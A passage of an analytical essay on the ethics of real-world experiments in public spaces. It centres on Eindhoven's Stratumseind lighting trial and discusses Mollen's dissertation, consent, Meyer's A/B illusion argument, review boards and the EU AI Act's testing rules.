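Mollen's dissertation is the fullest treatment of this problem since Taylor's article. It examines real-world research, Mollen's term for testing interventions in the everyday settings where people would eventually use them. Its examples include self-driving cars, dating websites and Stratumseind. Mollen concludes that such research needs rules and independent oversight, but that the rules can't simply be copied from medicine.

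### A street-light trial by the book

Informed consent is the first rule that doesn't work on a public street. If it took two minutes to explain the trial to each of the street's 15,000 weekend visitors and collect a signature, staff would need 500 hours per weekend. Some visitors were only 14 and many would be drunk, so many of the signatures would be worthless. Explaining the trial might also distort the results, since people who know the lamps are meant to calm them may behave differently.

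Even if the city had enough staff to ask every visitor for consent, and every visitor were sober enough to give it, everyone on the street would still share the same light. The city cannot keep the old lamps on for one woman who refuses, so it must either ignore her refusal or cancel the trial for everybody. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore allow any one visitor to stop the trial.

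The right to withdraw works a little better on a street. A visitor can leave within a few minutes, although a bartender halfway through a shift cannot. Withdrawing data is harder. The observers' ratings of the street's mood contain nothing about any one visitor that the lab could delete. Camera footage does, but the lab can find a visitor in it only if it can recognise her, which careful designers try to prevent. In the interview from Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities, Thijs Turèl of the AMS Institute describes low-resolution cameras that turn passers-by into blurred pixels, so that nobody can ever work out who they were. On a street, this probably protects people better than a right to withdraw their data, but a lab that uses such cameras can no longer offer that right.

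Ethics review works almost as well on a public street as in a hospital, because a committee can review a plan without a list of participants' names. A committee could have asked what earlier laboratory tests showed, who wanted the results, and when the team would stop if things went badly. It might also have improved the science by noticing, for example, that the observers could presumably see which light was on.

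Weighing risk against benefit is harder on a public street than in a clinic. Mollen takes two methods from the philosopher Hansson. One compares the total risk to everyone with the total benefit. The other requires that each person stand to gain more than she risks. Mollen argues that researchers cannot use either method if they do not know whom they are exposing to risk.

That seems too pessimistic about the totals, since a committee can estimate what might happen to 15,000 people without knowing who they are. If Kanters was right about bright white light, a trial that used it alongside coloured light might cause fights. With seven or eight violent incidents in a normal week, an increase of a tenth would mean about 20 more in six months. Some would only be insults, but others could be serious for whoever got hit, and the increase would be too small to notice quickly. A committee could reasonably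 demand that the team leave out the white light or set a strict limit. Hansson's person-by-person test does fail, because a tourist who visits once takes the risk and gains nothing from a safer street next year.

After a study, researchers should also normally explain any deception to their subjects and compensate anyone the research has harmed. On Stratumseind, the team could have published an explanation, but it had no way to contact the people who had been there. Compensation would have been nearly impossible to obtain, because someone who was punched could hardly prove that the lamps caused the attack.

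### Not knowing who the subjects are

Many research ethics norms assume that researchers know who their subjects are, but outside the laboratory they often do not. Mollen calls this the identification problem. Other scholars had noticed that it affects informed consent, and Mollen shows that it also affects withdrawal, compensation, debriefing, the fair selection of subjects and the protection of vulnerable people.

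It is hard to identify the research subjects on a public street, partly because it is not obvious who counts as one. A taxi driver waiting at the corner of Stratumseind, for example, may or may not be a subject of the lighting trial. The practical difficulty depends on how much control the researchers have over the place. Facebook can in theory list every account whose feed it alters, and Amazon knows who works in a warehouse where it tests a robot, but anyone can walk onto Stratumseind. Similarly, when the Dutch police gave 100 officers body cameras in 2017, nobody could have known in advance whom they would film.

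The political scientists McDermott and Hatemi reject this excuse. In a passage that Mollen quotes, they argue that anyone who can manipulate millions of people can also obtain consent from millions, and they point to billboards, radio and phone alerts. But their examples, such as warnings about fires and road closures, are announcements, which don't ask anyone to agree. Their argument shows that researchers can inform a crowd they cannot identify, which is less than consent but much more than visitors to Stratumseind got. A sign at each end of the street would have cost very little. Turèl was working on guidelines for stickers that tell passers-by what a sensor records, who owns it and where to complain.

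### Having to take the experiment with the street

A sign would still leave visitors with a poor choice. In a chapter written with Michael Klenk, Mollen calls this coupling, meaning that two options that used to be separate can now only be chosen together. Before the trial, you could decide separately whether to go out on Stratumseind and whether to volunteer for a lighting experiment at the university. Once the experiment moves to the street, going out makes you a subject, and you can refuse only by staying away.

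Many ordinary things also come as packages, such as a toll road, which you cannot use without paying the toll. Mollen and Klenk reply that drivers know about the toll, and that a road built as a toll road never took away a free option. They concede that turning a free road into a toll road is much more like an experiment on a street, and may deserve the same questions.

Making people take part in an experiment in order to use a place is worse when they must give up more to avoid it, when the experiment could harm them more, and when they have less control over the arrangement. In some places, it is easy to offer use without participation. A website can show different versions to different users, and in 2017 Schiphol airport tested facial recognition at a single boarding gate, where passengers could choose whether to take part. A street has only one set of lamps, so everyone there at the same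 time is under the same lighting. The city could announce that it will use the experimental light only on Fridays, but the Friday and Saturday crowds might then differ for reasons unrelated to the light.

By this standard the lighting trial was a fairly mild case, at least for visitors, who could drink somewhere else. An experimental home is much worse. Someone who regrets letting researchers install a device in their own house can have it removed and carry on as before, but someone living in a house that belongs to the experiment has to move out. Mollen cites an estimate that moving house in Britain cost about £7,000 on average in 2020, and also mentions the strain on people's mental health and the difficulty of finding another affordable home. Couples may also disagree about whether to leave.

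Mollen argues that these costs effectively penalize residents for withdrawing, even if unintentionally, and that using a laboratory as someone's main residence is therefore ethically problematic. The lab could pay for the move and find the resident another home, but Mollen prefers to admit only temporary residents who have a home to go back to.

This is convincing where the tenancy depends on taking part. But tenants on ordinary fixed-term contracts also have to move out eventually, so the need to move cannot be the whole objection. If residents under Helmond's revised plan could stop sharing data at any time and keep the house, most of the problem would disappear, though anyone who had come to rely on the savings would still be under pressure to keep sharing.

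### Whether everyone should follow the same rules

Mollen also gives a practical reason to apply research ethics rules to cities and companies as well as universities. Otherwise, partners can deliberately avoid review in the way Facebook and Cornell did unintentionally. Mollen calls this regulatory arbitrage. It can also happen between places. Researchers may prefer regions with little oversight or people who know little about the risks, and the least protected would then bear the most risk.

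Applying the same rules to companies and universities could also mean having no rules for anyone. As the law professor James Grimmelmann pointed out about social media, if companies may experiment without consent or review, universities can fairly ask why they may not. Mollen would rather raise the standard for companies, but acknowledges that the dissertation does not defend this choice. The lighting trial suggests one defence, since a review would have taken little effort and might well have caught real problems.

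If the norms do not fit, researchers could redesign their studies so that they know every subject, but they would lose much of the realism that made the street attractive. They could also look for a good enough reason to break each norm, but they would need many such reasons. Mollen recommends writing new norms instead, though the dissertation only lays the groundwork for them.

All this supports Taylor's main claim, that experiments on city residents need research ethics whoever runs them. It also weakens one of her reasons, because refusing and leaving, the "avenues of resistance" she valued, are least effective on a street. That leaves mostly a committee, which can protect visitors but gives them no power. Taylor allowed for this by asking which norms would be appropriate instead of assuming that hospital norms would work.

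### Is it worse to test a policy than to impose it?

Eindhoven could have fitted orange lamps along the whole street without asking anybody or measuring anything. It seems odd that the city should need permission only if it wants to find out whether they work.

The American bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer has given the most attention to this oddity. Her law review article *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) calls it the A/B illusion, after the A/B test, in which a company gives two groups different versions of something and compares the results. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), a post about a newspaper article she wrote with Christopher Chabris, she gives the example of a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what their colleagues save. The executive may send the letter to everybody on a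 hunch, or to nobody. Meyer argues that sending it to a random half of employees to learn whether it helps should therefore not cause outrage.

Meyer's *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* (2018) states the more general principle that taking away people's choice between two conditions is normally wrong only if they had a right to that choice outside the experiment. Nobody has a right to choose the colour of the street lights, so on this view the lighting trial took away no choice that visitors were entitled to.

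Researchers dispute whether the public suffers from this illusion. According to Nautilus' *Our aversion to A/B testing on humans is dangerous*, many people who read about an A/B test objected that nobody had asked for consent, but fewer than 1% mentioned consent when a leader imposed one of the same untested policies on everyone. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a statistical problem in the original research, and correcting it removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested. In six studies of their own, published as *Critical Condition*, people accepted a company's experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when it involved deception and no consent.

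None of this can settle what a city owes its residents, because people may tolerate something they are entitled to refuse. But the result of *Critical Condition* suggests that a committee could sensibly ask whether visitors would accept the worst lighting in the trial if the city simply installed it.

Meyer's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that experimenting is wrong in itself, but it covers much less of what happened on Stratumseind than it might seem to. She defends low-risk tests in which the people at risk also stand to benefit, and in which asking for consent would invalidate the results. She contrasts these with tests on "transient passers-by with no ongoing relationship to the company". Regular visitors might count as beneficiaries, since they would enjoy a calmer street, but tourists would not. She also excludes research for purposes unrelated to the subjects, and the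 partners in this lab hoped to sell what they learned to other cities. The argument does not cover CityPulse's sensors either, because the project was not evaluating untested microphones that visitors already lived with.

Meyer also expects experimenters to respond to what they find. If they keep a practice despite important results, they may have to tell the people affected. Eindhoven apparently kept its orange lamps without telling visitors that the trial had not shown that the lamps worked.

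Meyer still thinks independent review is especially important when nobody asks the subjects for consent, and she has repeatedly supported explaining such studies to them afterwards. She and Taylor disagree less than you might expect, since both would have wanted outsiders to examine the lighting trial. Meyer's argument mainly shows that the lack of individual consent does not necessarily make the trial wrong.

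### The case for nudging in the public interest

In the interview from Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities, one speaker briefly defends what Eindhoven did. The speaker acknowledges that some people find unconscious influence morally problematic, but thinks a government may consider it if it serves a public interest and the alternative would intrude more on people's lives. The article doesn't name the speaker, but it is probably Sabrina Huizenga, because the remark comes after her comments and before Turèl's next ones.

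These conditions are reasonable, and most people would choose orange lamps on Stratumseind over stricter measures, such as searching visitors at the entrance or closing the bars early. But a nudge can only replace a stricter measure if it works, and by Kanters's own account the lamps had no measurable effect. The city's commercial aims are also a much weaker excuse for influencing visitors without their knowledge.

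Besides, the defence does not justify secrecy. According to the introduction to the interview, residents' willing participation depends on transparency. Warm light may well relax people even when they know its purpose, and if it does, a city that has finished testing has no reason to hide that purpose. A trial might need to withhold some details until it ends, and a committee would be useful in such cases.

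### Who could approve a trial

A city already controls its lamp posts, so it could refuse access to any project that has not passed an independent review. Mollen suggests something similar for public space in general. The rule would apply to companies and universities alike, and it would make approval part of the lab from the start. But Eindhoven would have been giving permission to a lab that its own official led, so someone else would have to make the decision, perhaps a national body or a committee that several cities share.

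The membership of a review board matters too. American review committees must include a non-scientist and somebody from outside the institution, but Meyer notes that one person often fills both roles and that such members may be unsure of their purpose. She suggests including people from the population under study. A city could go further and let a citizens' assembly, drawn by lot, act as the review board. This would address Taylor's political objection better than a consent form would, because residents could discuss whether anyone should be developing ways to calm crowds at all. The assembly would need expert advice on risk, and it would have to include visitors from out of town and 14-year-olds. Its approval would authorise the trial on the public's behalf, but would not mean that each visitor had agreed to it.

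Funders could also insist on review. Mollen explains that research ethics rules already tend to depend on who funds the research, since American federal rules cover federally funded research and applicants for EU funding must follow the EU's ethical guidelines. De-escalate received money from NWO and Trillion received money from the EU, so either funder could have demanded a review of everything the partners did, including the work of companies and police. But the lab depended mostly on equipment donated by companies, and a project supported this way can ignore a funder's conditions.

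### What the EU's AI Act would require

Mollen takes inspiration from the AI Act because it applies to companies and public bodies as well as universities, and because developers must comply if they want to sell their product. The Act has rules for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox (a test scheme supervised by an authority). The developer must submit a testing plan, limit how long the test runs, protect vulnerable groups and make sure people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Subjects must give informed consent.

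The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 applies these testing rules to a list of high-risk uses, including some in policing, employment, education and biometrics. An exception for law enforcement allows testing without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and that the tester deletes their personal data afterwards. The plan needs outside approval, but from a market surveillance authority rather than an ethics committee.

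The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, developers can sell these systems without meeting those duties, so they have less to lose by ignoring the Act.

The lighting trial was the lab's clearest experiment on people, yet it would almost certainly fall outside the Act's testing rules. People in a control room set the colour of the lamps, so there was no AI to regulate. Even if software had chosen the colour, calming a crowd with street lights is not on the list.

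It is less clear whether the Act's rules would apply to CityPulse. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, and software that listens for aggression in people's voices might qualify. But under the preamble, detecting a raised voice does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, so the developers could argue that they were only detecting fights. If the rules did apply, the police could plausibly say that asking 15,000 people for consent would make the test impossible. They would then have to ensure that the test harmed none of those people. An alert that sends officers to question a cheerful stag party would arguably break that condition, so the safest course would be to run the software without sending alerts to officers and compare the alerts with police records later.
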